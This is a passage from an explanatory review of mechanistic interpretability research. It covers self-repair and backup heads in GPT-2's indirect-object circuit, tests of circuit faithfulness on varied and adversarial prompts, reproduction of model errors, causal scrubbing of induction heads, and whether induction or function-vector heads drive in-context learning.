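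The remaining 61% came from other heads, and the explanation for this part is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads pay less attention to a name when the name movers are already copying it. But when they removed the part of the name movers' output that directly represents the name, most backup heads hardly changed. The backup heads must be responding to some other signal, which the study did not identify.

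Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on general text. They ablated heads one at a time in several model families, using a million tokens of training data for most of the smaller models. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because other parts of the model make up the remaining 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial and erratic. The same head might be barely repaired on one word and over-repaired on the next, where removing it improved the prediction.

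Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms behind self-repair. The first is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. This made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they call directional rather than precise. The second is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less once the head is gone. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt. In the model they checked, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the most heavily repaired words. They gave no total for how much self-repair the two mechanisms explain, and they doubted that it has a single explanation.

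They also reported that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes copy names on other text when no heads have been removed. The label "backup" therefore describes how these heads behave on IOI prompts, and they may not serve specifically to compensate for missing heads.

### Emergency backup or constant opposition

Research in 2026 examined whether the backup heads switch on after a failure or respond all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they respond all the time. Instead of deleting name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they varied the signal λ from these heads, from its normal value (+1) through neutral (0) to the signal for the other name (−1). They then fitted each later head's contribution to the answer with a straight line:

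contribution = a + γλ

If a head switches on only when the name movers fail, its output should stay level and then jump. If it always opposes the name movers in proportion to their signal, its output should instead follow a straight line with a negative slope γ. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit fitted such lines. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, which was seven times the next largest. Two backup heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero.

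The tenth head, negative name mover 11.10, gave a curve instead of a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 11.10 responds to the name movers mostly through head 10.7. When they controlled head 10.7 as well, the share of variance explained by a straight line rose from 41% to 97%. Their explanation saved the law from an exception, but they had tested it in a way that could have counted against it.

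Their account rules out a sudden switch in the seven heads, which the original description of heads "taking over" allowed. The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well, because the extra values they tested lay between those they had used to fit the lines.

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant, but their measurements also suggest a gradual response. Together, the eight backup heads added 0.57 to the logit difference before the researchers removed the name movers and 1.68 afterwards, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. When the researchers held the eight heads at their normal output after the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backup heads do some of the repair, but about two thirds of the original logit difference of 2.57 remained.

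Gong and colleagues also found a better list of eight backup heads than the original. They ranked all the other heads by how much more their removal mattered once the name movers were gone. Holding the top eight at their normal output caused a drop of 0.90, and adding them to a circuit without backups improved completeness more than adding the original eight did.

In Pythia-410M, too, the negative heads and the backup heads seem to respond to different signals. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied that model's retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text. Blocking only the direct input from these heads to later ones made the negative heads suppress copying less. It did not make the backup heads take over, although fully removing the retrieval heads did. This fits the earlier finding in GPT-2 that backup heads respond to something other than the name itself, but what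 that signal is remains unknown.

### Evidence against a role when other parts can compensate

Explaining the result with backup heads complicates every later circuit study. Before 2022, a researcher who removed a head and saw no change could conclude that the head was unimportant. Researchers now also have to consider that the head may be important and that other parts may have compensated for its removal. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects backup heads to what philosophers call preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and so stops a second cause from producing it. Tests that remove one part at a time can miss both causes.

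More measurements on the intact model won't always reveal a backup head. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can have the same activations, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing. Researchers can distinguish the two only by removing the primary heads.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery, because the goal there is only to establish whether a part belongs in the circuit, and partial repair rarely hides the most important parts. The IOI circuit fits that argument poorly, since the repair was nearly complete and hid the three heads that contribute most.

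Someone defending a mechanistic account could now explain away any failed ablation by saying that other parts of the model compensated. This explanation is ad hoc unless they name those parts, because otherwise no one can check it. If the named parts produce the same output before and after the ablation, they did not compensate. If their output changes, holding it at its pre-ablation value while the head is ablated should reveal the predicted drop in performance. If performance still doesn't drop, the original null result is again evidence against the head's proposed role.

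Claims about backup heads can fail in a similar way. If eight heads are backups for the name movers, they should become more important when the name movers are removed, but not when other equally important heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. They then tested how well their method ranked the documented backups above other heads, where 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.94 after removing the real name movers and averaged 0.40 after removing the matched sets. If the two scores had been close, "backup name mover" would have been the wrong description, since the heads would have been responding to damage in general. The method is much weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests covering four types of head, its ranking had an average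 correlation of only 0.12 with each head's actual share of the repair.

Later heads can compensate for a removed name mover, but they cannot change its weights or its direct effect on the logits, both of which show whether it copies names. A head that does not raise the logit of the name it attends to is not a name mover, whatever happens when it is removed. The S-inhibition heads act through other heads, so they need a different test, which is whether changing their signal shifts the name movers' attention back towards "John". Wang and colleagues found that it does.

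A large drop after an ablation needs checking too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that code can ablate the wrong quantity and that removing almost anything may disrupt a task. It recommends comparing the result with the effect of ablating matched control heads on fresh prompts. It also reports that an effect that looks specific to one task can fail to replicate.

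## Prompts and errors the GPT-2 name circuit gets wrong

Ablating heads tests the name circuit on the kind of prompt that Wang and colleagues used to find it. Changing the prompts is a harder test because the account must predict results that weren't used to build it. Since 2024, researchers have tested prompts that repeat the second name, searched for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most, and examined the prompts that GPT-2 small itself gets wrong.

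### Repeating both names

The circuit discards the repeated name, which works only if one of the names occurs just once. Wang and colleagues used this to write prompts that should mislead the model, such as "Anna and Ben sat down. Anna smiled. Ben spoke to". GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of them, against 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence named Ben instead of Anna, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

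The circuit correctly predicted that these prompts would make the model less accurate, but it also implied a larger effect than the one observed. When both names are repeated, the procedure gives no basis for choosing between them, so the model should be wrong almost half the time, yet its error rate was only 23%.

In 2024, other researchers turned this into a systematic test. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, and their TripleIO prompts mention it three times. GPT-2 small still chose the right name on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts. They then ran the published circuit alone on the same prompts and scored its faithfulness as a plain ratio:

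| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for the right name shrinks by almost two thirds between the first row and the last, while the circuit's preference hardly changes. The circuit did better on these prompts than the model it is supposed to explain, although it should have failed on them.

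The researchers traced this to the knockout procedure and called the effect "S2 hacking", after the usual label for the second mention of the subject (here, the second "Ben"). It works as follows:

1. The published circuit keeps each head only at certain positions in the text. The heads that detect repeated names stay active only at S2.
2. In the intact model, the same heads can also detect that "Anna" is repeated. Wang and colleagues had noticed that on such prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Anna" as well as the second "Ben".
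3. When the circuit runs alone, an average replaces the output of the repeat-detecting heads at the second "Anna", which removes the evidence that "Anna" is repeated.
4. The S-inhibition heads therefore learn of only one repeated name, "Ben". The name movers avoid it and copy "Anna".

The choice of which positions to keep in effect determined which name the circuit would discard. If this explanation is right, keeping the repeat-detecting heads active at the second "Anna" as well should lower the circuit's logit difference towards the model's. The explanation does not account for why the intact model gets 89% right, since nothing in the intact model is ablated.

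The researchers also searched for new circuits on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. Both circuits they found contained all the heads of the original, and 92% of the connections overlapped for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. They concluded that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well.

That conclusion is fair if it means that the model uses the same heads on all three kinds of prompt. A circuit diagram could easily have failed that test, and the result would be useful to a developer who wanted to know where in the model to look. The conclusion is much less convincing as a claim about the algorithm, because faithfulness rose from 0.9 to almost 2.6, where 1 would match the full model. That is an improvement only in task performance, since the circuit has lost whatever makes these prompts hard for the model.

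The gap between the circuit's preference and the model's grows from 0.37 on ordinary prompts to 0.60 on DoubleIO and 1.95 on TripleIO, so the mismatch is real. The ratio score inflates the TripleIO figure because it divides by the model's preference, which is 1.227 on those prompts and 3.484 on ordinary ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that extreme scores on individual prompts tend to occur where the model's preference is weak, and argues that they often reflect the definition of the score rather than a defective circuit.

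### The same heads with different inputs

Even a node overlap of 100% is not strong evidence for a shared mechanism, because a head can do the same job in different ways. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and recorded which heads were involved and what signals each one received. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, according to which name comes first. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives markedly different signals in each. When the indirect object is the second name, several heads tag it as the second item of a pair, and 9.9 uses that tag. When the indirect object is the first name, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

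Differences in wiring are weak evidence of different mechanisms too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Although the circuits looked specialised, connections found with one group of words also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So the 8% and 15% of connections that did not match in the DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits may not reflect a different mechanism.

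A better test is to find a circuit on one version of a task and run it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this with IOI variants that differed in the number of people, the grammar or the type of name. They compared seven pairs of variants for GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits stayed faithful on the other variant's prompts, and in the seventh, neither did. An automated method found these circuits, so the result does not directly refute the circuit that Wang and colleagues published. But it counts against the idea that GPT-2 small has a single IOI mechanism that any reasonable set of prompts will reveal.

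Rai and colleagues also explain how a circuit could look general when it isn't. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, they found one circuit for addition and another for tracking which object is in which box. Each had low faithfulness on the other's task (−0.17 and 0.12). A single circuit found on a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Most of its connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so a high score on varied prompts may only mean that the search combined several mechanisms.

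Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates activate different circuits for IOI and two other tasks, and they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. If they are right, researchers will have to narrow most circuit accounts to particular templates. That would be legitimate where the mechanism explains why the account holds for some templates and not others, as Franco and colleagues begin to do for two name orders.

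### Searching for the worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, kept to ordinary IOI prompts and looked for those on which the circuit does worst. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every possible next word:

divergence = sum over all words of (model's probability) × log(model's probability / circuit's probability)

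The measure is zero if the circuit and the full model agree completely, and large if the circuit gives a low probability to a word to which the model gives a high one. The researchers used resample ablation and paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, which gave one million pairs.

They tested two other published circuits in the same way. The docstring circuit, in a small four-layer transformer, predicts which argument of a Python function its documentation will describe next. The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. They then repeated the tests with replacement prompts that matched the original more closely, like those used in the studies that found the circuits. For IOI, these prompts kept the original's place and object.

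| Circuit | Mean, any replacement | Worst, any replacement | Mean, matched | Worst, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The worst IOI case was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", by a wide margin. The circuit's top three were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the replacement prompt.

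Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso fill the rest of the model with activations from a prompt about a different object in a different place. They argue that this is fair because the published account gives neither the object nor the place any role in choosing the name, so changing them should do no harm. That prediction failed, but the failure does not show that the object helps to choose the name. Activations from the other prompt could also disrupt the output in a general way, and the circuit's preference for "them" suggests that some did.

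The matched results are more damaging because the circuit fails at the exact choice it is meant to explain, so a critic cannot dismiss them by objecting that KL divergence counts irrelevant words. In all ten of the worst matched cases that the two researchers list, the model predicted the right name and the circuit predicted the subject. In one, Jacob gives a necklace, the model predicts "Stephen", and the circuit predicts "Jacob" by more than six logits over any other word. Such failures are rare, however. The average divergence was 0.59, and 99% of matched pairs scored below 2.5.

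The circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, although basketballs also appear among the worst cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hypothesized that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active around romantic objects, and they left the mechanism for later work. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which contained the argument name "file", and the circuit tended to predict that name.

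The greater-than circuit passed this kind of test. Even in its ten worst cases with unmatched replacements, its top answer was the same as the model's. It did worst in these cases because the original year was late in the century, which leaves few valid answers, and the replacement year was early, which leaves many.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples such a test needs. After 1,282 random prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that the true 95th percentile of divergence lies at or below the 96th percentile of the sample. The guarantee does not cover the worst 5% of prompts, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

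The object also seems to affect the intact model. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts with eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. They scored the first word the model generated, so an answer such as "the" counted as a failure even if the model preferred the right name to the wrong one.

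Their first explanation was that an internal feature for cryptographic keys responded to the word and interfered with the choice of name. If so, removing the feature should have restored the right answers, but accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four of five repetitions with different random prompts, another feature had the strongest link to failure. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi explicitly withdrew the mechanistic explanation and specified which test it had failed, but they kept the finding about behaviour.

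### Reproducing the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small rarely makes mistakes on IOI when it only has to choose between the two names. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without explaining any of the errors. They therefore scored circuits separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. On the second group, a circuit is counted as correct only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model.

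They tested the published circuits for IOI and docstrings, along with circuits from three automated search methods called ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. These are some of the results with mean ablation:

| Task | Circuit | Model's right answers matched | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Published | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI | ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI | EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
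| IOI | Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring | Published | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring | EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% |

IOI has only two candidate answers, so when the published circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's errors, it gives the right name. This happens on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. As on TripleIO, the circuit is better at the task than the model. Its normalised faithfulness was 0.956, which would usually count as excellent. The automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, with no reward for right answers, but the circuits they found also failed to reproduce most of the errors.

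The pattern is common but not universal. The EAP-IG docstring circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than right answers, though it matched only about two thirds of either. With resample ablation, the published docstring circuit's gap between right answers and errors fell from 41 points to 8, mainly because the circuit then matched fewer than half of the right answers. A small gap can therefore mean either that a circuit explains errors well or that it explains both errors and right answers poorly.

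Zhang and colleagues considered whether the search methods are given too few errors. On one set of science questions from the MIB benchmark, Gemma-2 answered 38% of the search examples incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate IOI experiment, they gave errors half the total weight during the search. The share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

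A stronger objection is that models often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied and a small disturbance can tip the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that the model had given by an equally narrow margin. For the published IOI circuit, this comparison reduced the gap between the share of right answers and the share of errors that the circuit reproduced only from 84 points to 80. For EAP-IG on IOI, the gap fell from 57 to 40. On several sets of science questions, narrow margins account for much of the gap. One Llama-3.1 circuit reproduced 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, less than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. The claim that circuits explain successes but not errors is therefore well supported for IOI and much weaker for the science questions.

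### Adding 63 nodes

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the published circuit. It consists of 26 nodes, each of which is one head at one position in the sentence. Counting all 144 heads at 25 kinds of position, there were 3,574 others they could add. Their search favoured additions with a high value of:

errors reproduced − 8 × (loss of agreement on right answers beyond half a percentage point) − a penalty for size

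The larger circuit has 63 more nodes than the published one. It was fixed before being tested on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of those errors, compared with 14.2% for the published circuit, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Because it reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, the net gain was 31 prompts in 26,000, which would barely change an overall agreement score.

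To control for the circuit's larger size, Zhang and colleagues added random sets of nodes with the same structure as the chosen set. The random sets reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. A second control kept the published circuit and shifted its output towards the subject's name until it had lost as many right answers as the larger circuit. This version reproduced 20% of the errors. So neither the extra size nor a general bias towards the subject explains the result.

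They also found two routes by which the added nodes change the answer. On the first, information about the object alters what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, which then copy the wrong name. Feeding only this altered signal into the published circuit produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 recovered errors. When they replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with the equivalent from a prompt about a snack, the model gave the right name on 107 of the 137. When they held the S-inhibition heads at their pre-swap output, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through those heads.

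The second route starts in the first layer, where five heads change how the model represents the indirect object's name. The name movers then retrieve the name less strongly, and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly. Transferring this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

This is repair by addition, and it has a better claim to be progressive than the original addition of backup heads. The search rewarded reproducing errors, so the rise to 75.1%, even on new prompts, is the result it was designed to produce. But the search did not reward finding an effect of the object, and this effect contradicts the old account, in which the object played no part. The search also used only mean ablation, yet under resample ablation the larger circuit still reproduced more errors (61% against 41%) and matched more right answers (98% against 91%).

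The larger circuit is open to objection because it has more than tripled in size, from 26 nodes to 89, and still misses a quarter of the errors. Zhang and colleagues traced two routes but did not identify a role for each of the 63 added nodes. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit they had set. They also do not know which property of an object matters, so the larger account can't be used to predict which objects will cause trouble.

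The same route might also be responsible for the kisses and necklaces, although in those cases the model was right and the circuit was wrong, the reverse of the cases that Zhang and colleagues repaired. Running the 89-node circuit on the romantic prompts would test this directly. A more demanding test would be to use the circuit to predict which new objects make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name, and only then run the model. If the predictions succeeded, the object route would be clearly progressive. If they failed, the 63 nodes would look more like a record of past errors than an explanation of them.

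## Induction heads and in-context learning

Four heads in the GPT-2 name circuit are induction heads, which help the circuit find the repeated name. Induction heads occur in transformers of every size that have more than one layer, and researchers have claimed that they do far more than help with one task. Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their survey.

### The mechanism and the two claims

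Suppose a text begins "red kite over the red". The induction mechanism predicts "kite" with two heads in different layers:

1. At "kite", a previous-token head in an earlier layer writes into the residual stream that the word before was "red".
2. At the second "red", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose record matches the current word. That position holds "kite", so the head raises the logit of "kite".

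The same rule completes any pattern of the form A B ... A with B, even if A and B are random tokens.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and it must raise that token's logit. The narrow claim that induction heads copy repeated patterns is therefore true by definition. Experiments could still have shown that large models lack such heads, or that the two-step mechanism doesn't explain them.

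The broad claim is much riskier. Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar heads also match tokens that are alike but not identical, and that these heads carry out most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late in a text than early in it, comparing its loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The term "in-context learning" more commonly refers to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

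They graded their own evidence, separating the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning from the claim that they contribute most of it:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

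The correlational evidence concerns timing. Induction heads formed in a short period of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. With a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

A second experiment tested a prediction that could easily have failed. One-layer models show little in-context learning, and they can't form induction heads because the mechanism needs two steps. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention calculation so that it could also match each position by the token before it, which lets a single layer do both steps. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, and earlier in training in deeper ones.

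The strongest evidence came from ablations in small models without MLPs, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they relied there on timing, on examples of induction heads that also handled more abstract patterns, and on the smooth trend from small models to large ones. They warned that some other ability might form at the same time and support both induction heads and other mechanisms, and that the mechanism might change later in training while the in-context learning score stayed constant.

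### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, wanted a stricter test than removing heads. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, sets out an algorithm that derives the test from the hypothesis itself:

1. Draw the model's computation as a graph, draw the proposed explanation as a simpler graph, and match each node of the explanation to a node of the model.
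2. Pick an input and work backwards from the output.
3. At each node that the hypothesis counts as important, pick a random second input for which the explanation gives that node the same value. Compute the node's activation from the second input, and apply the same rule to everything that feeds into the node.
4. At each node that the hypothesis counts as unimportant, use the activation from any random input.
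5. Measure the loss of the resulting patchwork, and average over many inputs.

For example, suppose researchers hypothesize that part A of a model encodes only whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3. Both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) meet that condition, so swapping A's activation between them should not raise the loss. If A also encodes the first number's exact value and the model uses it, the loss will rise.

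This makes causal scrubbing a test of roles as well as importance. The result is usually a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the loss when the parts under study receive unrelated inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps did not raise the loss overall.

### Refining the induction account

The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers picked out two induction heads and a previous-token head from their attention patterns. They used web text, keeping only prompts that ended in tokens after which copying tends to help. The model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text.

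An attention head compares a query computed from the current position with a key from each earlier position to decide where to attend, then copies a value from there. The first hypothesis, the two-step mechanism, was that the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the previous-token head, and the value only on the token to be copied. These claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss when tested separately and 35% when tested together, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

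The researchers then revised the hypothesis five times:

| Version | What changed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | | 35% |
| Refinement 1 | Every first-layer head may contribute, but only through its average attention to the current or previous token | 62% |
| Refinement 2 | Queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Refinement 3 | The previous-token head, and three heads that attend to copies of the current token, run without any swaps | 91% |
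| Refinement 4 | As refinement 2, but those three heads count as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Refinement 5 | As refinement 4, but the previous-token head may behave differently near certain quotation marks, full stops and short words such as "a" and "to" | 89% |

The rising score is weak evidence of progress. Each of the first three refinements let more information through, so the score was likely to rise whether or not the new version described the mechanism better. A hypothesis that allowed no swaps would score 100% without explaining anything. The three revisions also fail Popper's rule that an added hypothesis must make a theory rule out more, because they made it rule out less.

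Refinement 4 is the exception, and the researchers made it because they thought refinement 3 was too weak a claim. They had noticed that the three heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Since these heads are in the first layer, a copy gives them the same information as the token itself. If the heads do nothing else, replacing the rest of their output should hardly change the result. The prediction held. The query side recovered 97% of the loss, against 98% when the heads ran untouched. The total fell by five points because refinement 4 again restricted the previous-token head. The researchers accepted a lower score for a claim that could more easily have failed, which is better evidence of learning than any of the increases in score.

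Refinement 5 looks more like fitting, because the researchers wrote its list of special cases after inspecting the head's behaviour. They called the result "clearly somewhat wrong" and reported no test of the final account on a second model. The percentages fell when they measured the loss on all tokens instead of the selected ones.

Redwood's researchers called their first hypothesis "quite incorrect". Some of the researchers behind the original induction-head paper had roughly predicted the result when Redwood described the experiment to them. So some of the people who knew the two-step mechanism best already regarded it as a simplification.

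A high score wouldn't have shown that the hypothesis was true, because false hypotheses can also score well. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that must guess a digit, 0 or 1, that it can't work out. On easy rounds it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. On hard rounds it gains 10 or loses 20, so it answers "I don't know". It averages 0.25 points. Suppose someone claims that it gives the correct answer on hard rounds. Scrubbing replaces half of the hard rounds with easy ones on which the model happened to guess that answer, and the average rises to about 2.6. An error like this can offset the drop in score from parts that a hypothesis leaves out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* found such cancellation in practice, with gains on some inputs hiding losses on others. It also found that the method can't detect whether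 a hypothesis is specific enough.

The appendix proposes letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis. If the added detail changes the predicted loss considerably, the original hypothesis omitted something important. However, the researchers had no rule for rewarding specific hypotheses. A commenter on the appendix also warned that a circuit that does well on only one measure may be overfitted to it.

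A few months later, one of the researchers wrote that they no longer knew what the percentages meant. Explanations that recover this much loss might be good enough for safety work, or too incomplete to be useful. The researcher suggested using the score to search for explanations, but judging them by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's named authors, later reviewed the work and wrote that the main contribution was "negative results about interpretability", which led the group to abandon such work. Shlegeris also thought the results had little influence on other researchers, partly because the method makes their explanations look bad.

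### Function-vector heads

Redwood studied how induction heads copy, but did not settle whether they drive in-context learning in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested that claim against another explanation, that in-context learning is driven by heads that carry a function vector. Two groups of researchers had found that some heads carry such a vector, which is a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as translating a word. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make it perform the task without useful examples.

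Yin and Steinhardt found these function-vector heads by averaging each head's output over prompts for a task, inserting that average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measuring how much the model's score for the right answer rose. They identified induction heads by measuring each head's attention on repeated random tokens.

They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Yet in most models, heads of one type typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the score for the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

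Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. At first, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did, as earlier studies had found, though less than removing function-vector heads. They then spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage, and the difference between the two types grew with model size. In the smallest model, they mattered about equally.

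The loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used gave a different ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the two measures capture different things, and that this explains much of the disagreement with earlier work.

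Yin and Steinhardt's selection method favours function-vector heads in the comparison. They chose these heads for their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads by their attention pattern on meaningless text. They reduced this bias by using different tasks for selection and testing, but the function-vector heads had still been chosen for their usefulness on the same general kind of task. Removing induction heads may also have caused only a small drop in performance because other heads compensated, as in the name circuit.

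Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined. The researchers never saw the reverse. This fits the 2022 warning that the mechanism might change during training.

They offered two conjectures. Models may need induction heads as a stepping stone to learning function vectors, though this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, but that fits poorly with the finding that removing those with low induction scores does great damage. One could test the first conjecture by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector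 heads still form, but the researchers left this to future work.

### What remains of the broad claim

The narrow claim still holds, though induction heads in at least one small model use more information than the two-step mechanism allows. The broad claim looks wrong for few-shot learning in models of one to seven billion parameters. Induction heads still matter for the loss measure, but having a larger effect than function-vector heads doesn't show that they account for most of the in-context learning it captures.

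Olsson and colleagues chose the loss measure in advance and explained how it differs from few-shot learning, so restricting the claim to that measure is not an excuse invented after the failure. But they also expected the measure to correlate with few-shot learning on average, and the restricted claim no longer covers the kind of in-context learning that interests most researchers.

Yin and Steinhardt's account replaces the few-shot part of the claim. It explains why earlier ablations seemed to support induction heads, and it leads to the untested prediction about training. But it may also be incomplete. The "reader" heads in Gao and Gao's circuit closely resemble the looser kind of induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed. Gao and Gao used arbitrary labels, which a model had to look up in the prompt, so the importance of each mechanism may depend on the task.

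### A withdrawn account of repetitive output

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a word or phrase. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, blamed induction heads. (They are a different team from the one that studied the name circuit.) They asked models to repeat a token up to 512 times and found that the models often overshot. They then calculated the induction heads' share of the total influence of all heads:

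toxicity ratio = influence of induction heads / influence of all heads

They called a model's state toxic when the ratio reached 0.65. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratio rose sharply during repetition and stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmarks. As a remedy, they weakened the induction heads more as the output grew longer.

This evidence was weak. They had selected the heads for their effect on a copying task, so the heads were likely to have a large influence during repetition whether or not they caused the model to get stuck. They also did not weaken an equal number of other heads for comparison. They wrote that the remedy made the model follow repetition counts accurately up to 512, but this is hard to reconcile with their table, where the model with the remedy scores 118.9 on the 512-repetition test.

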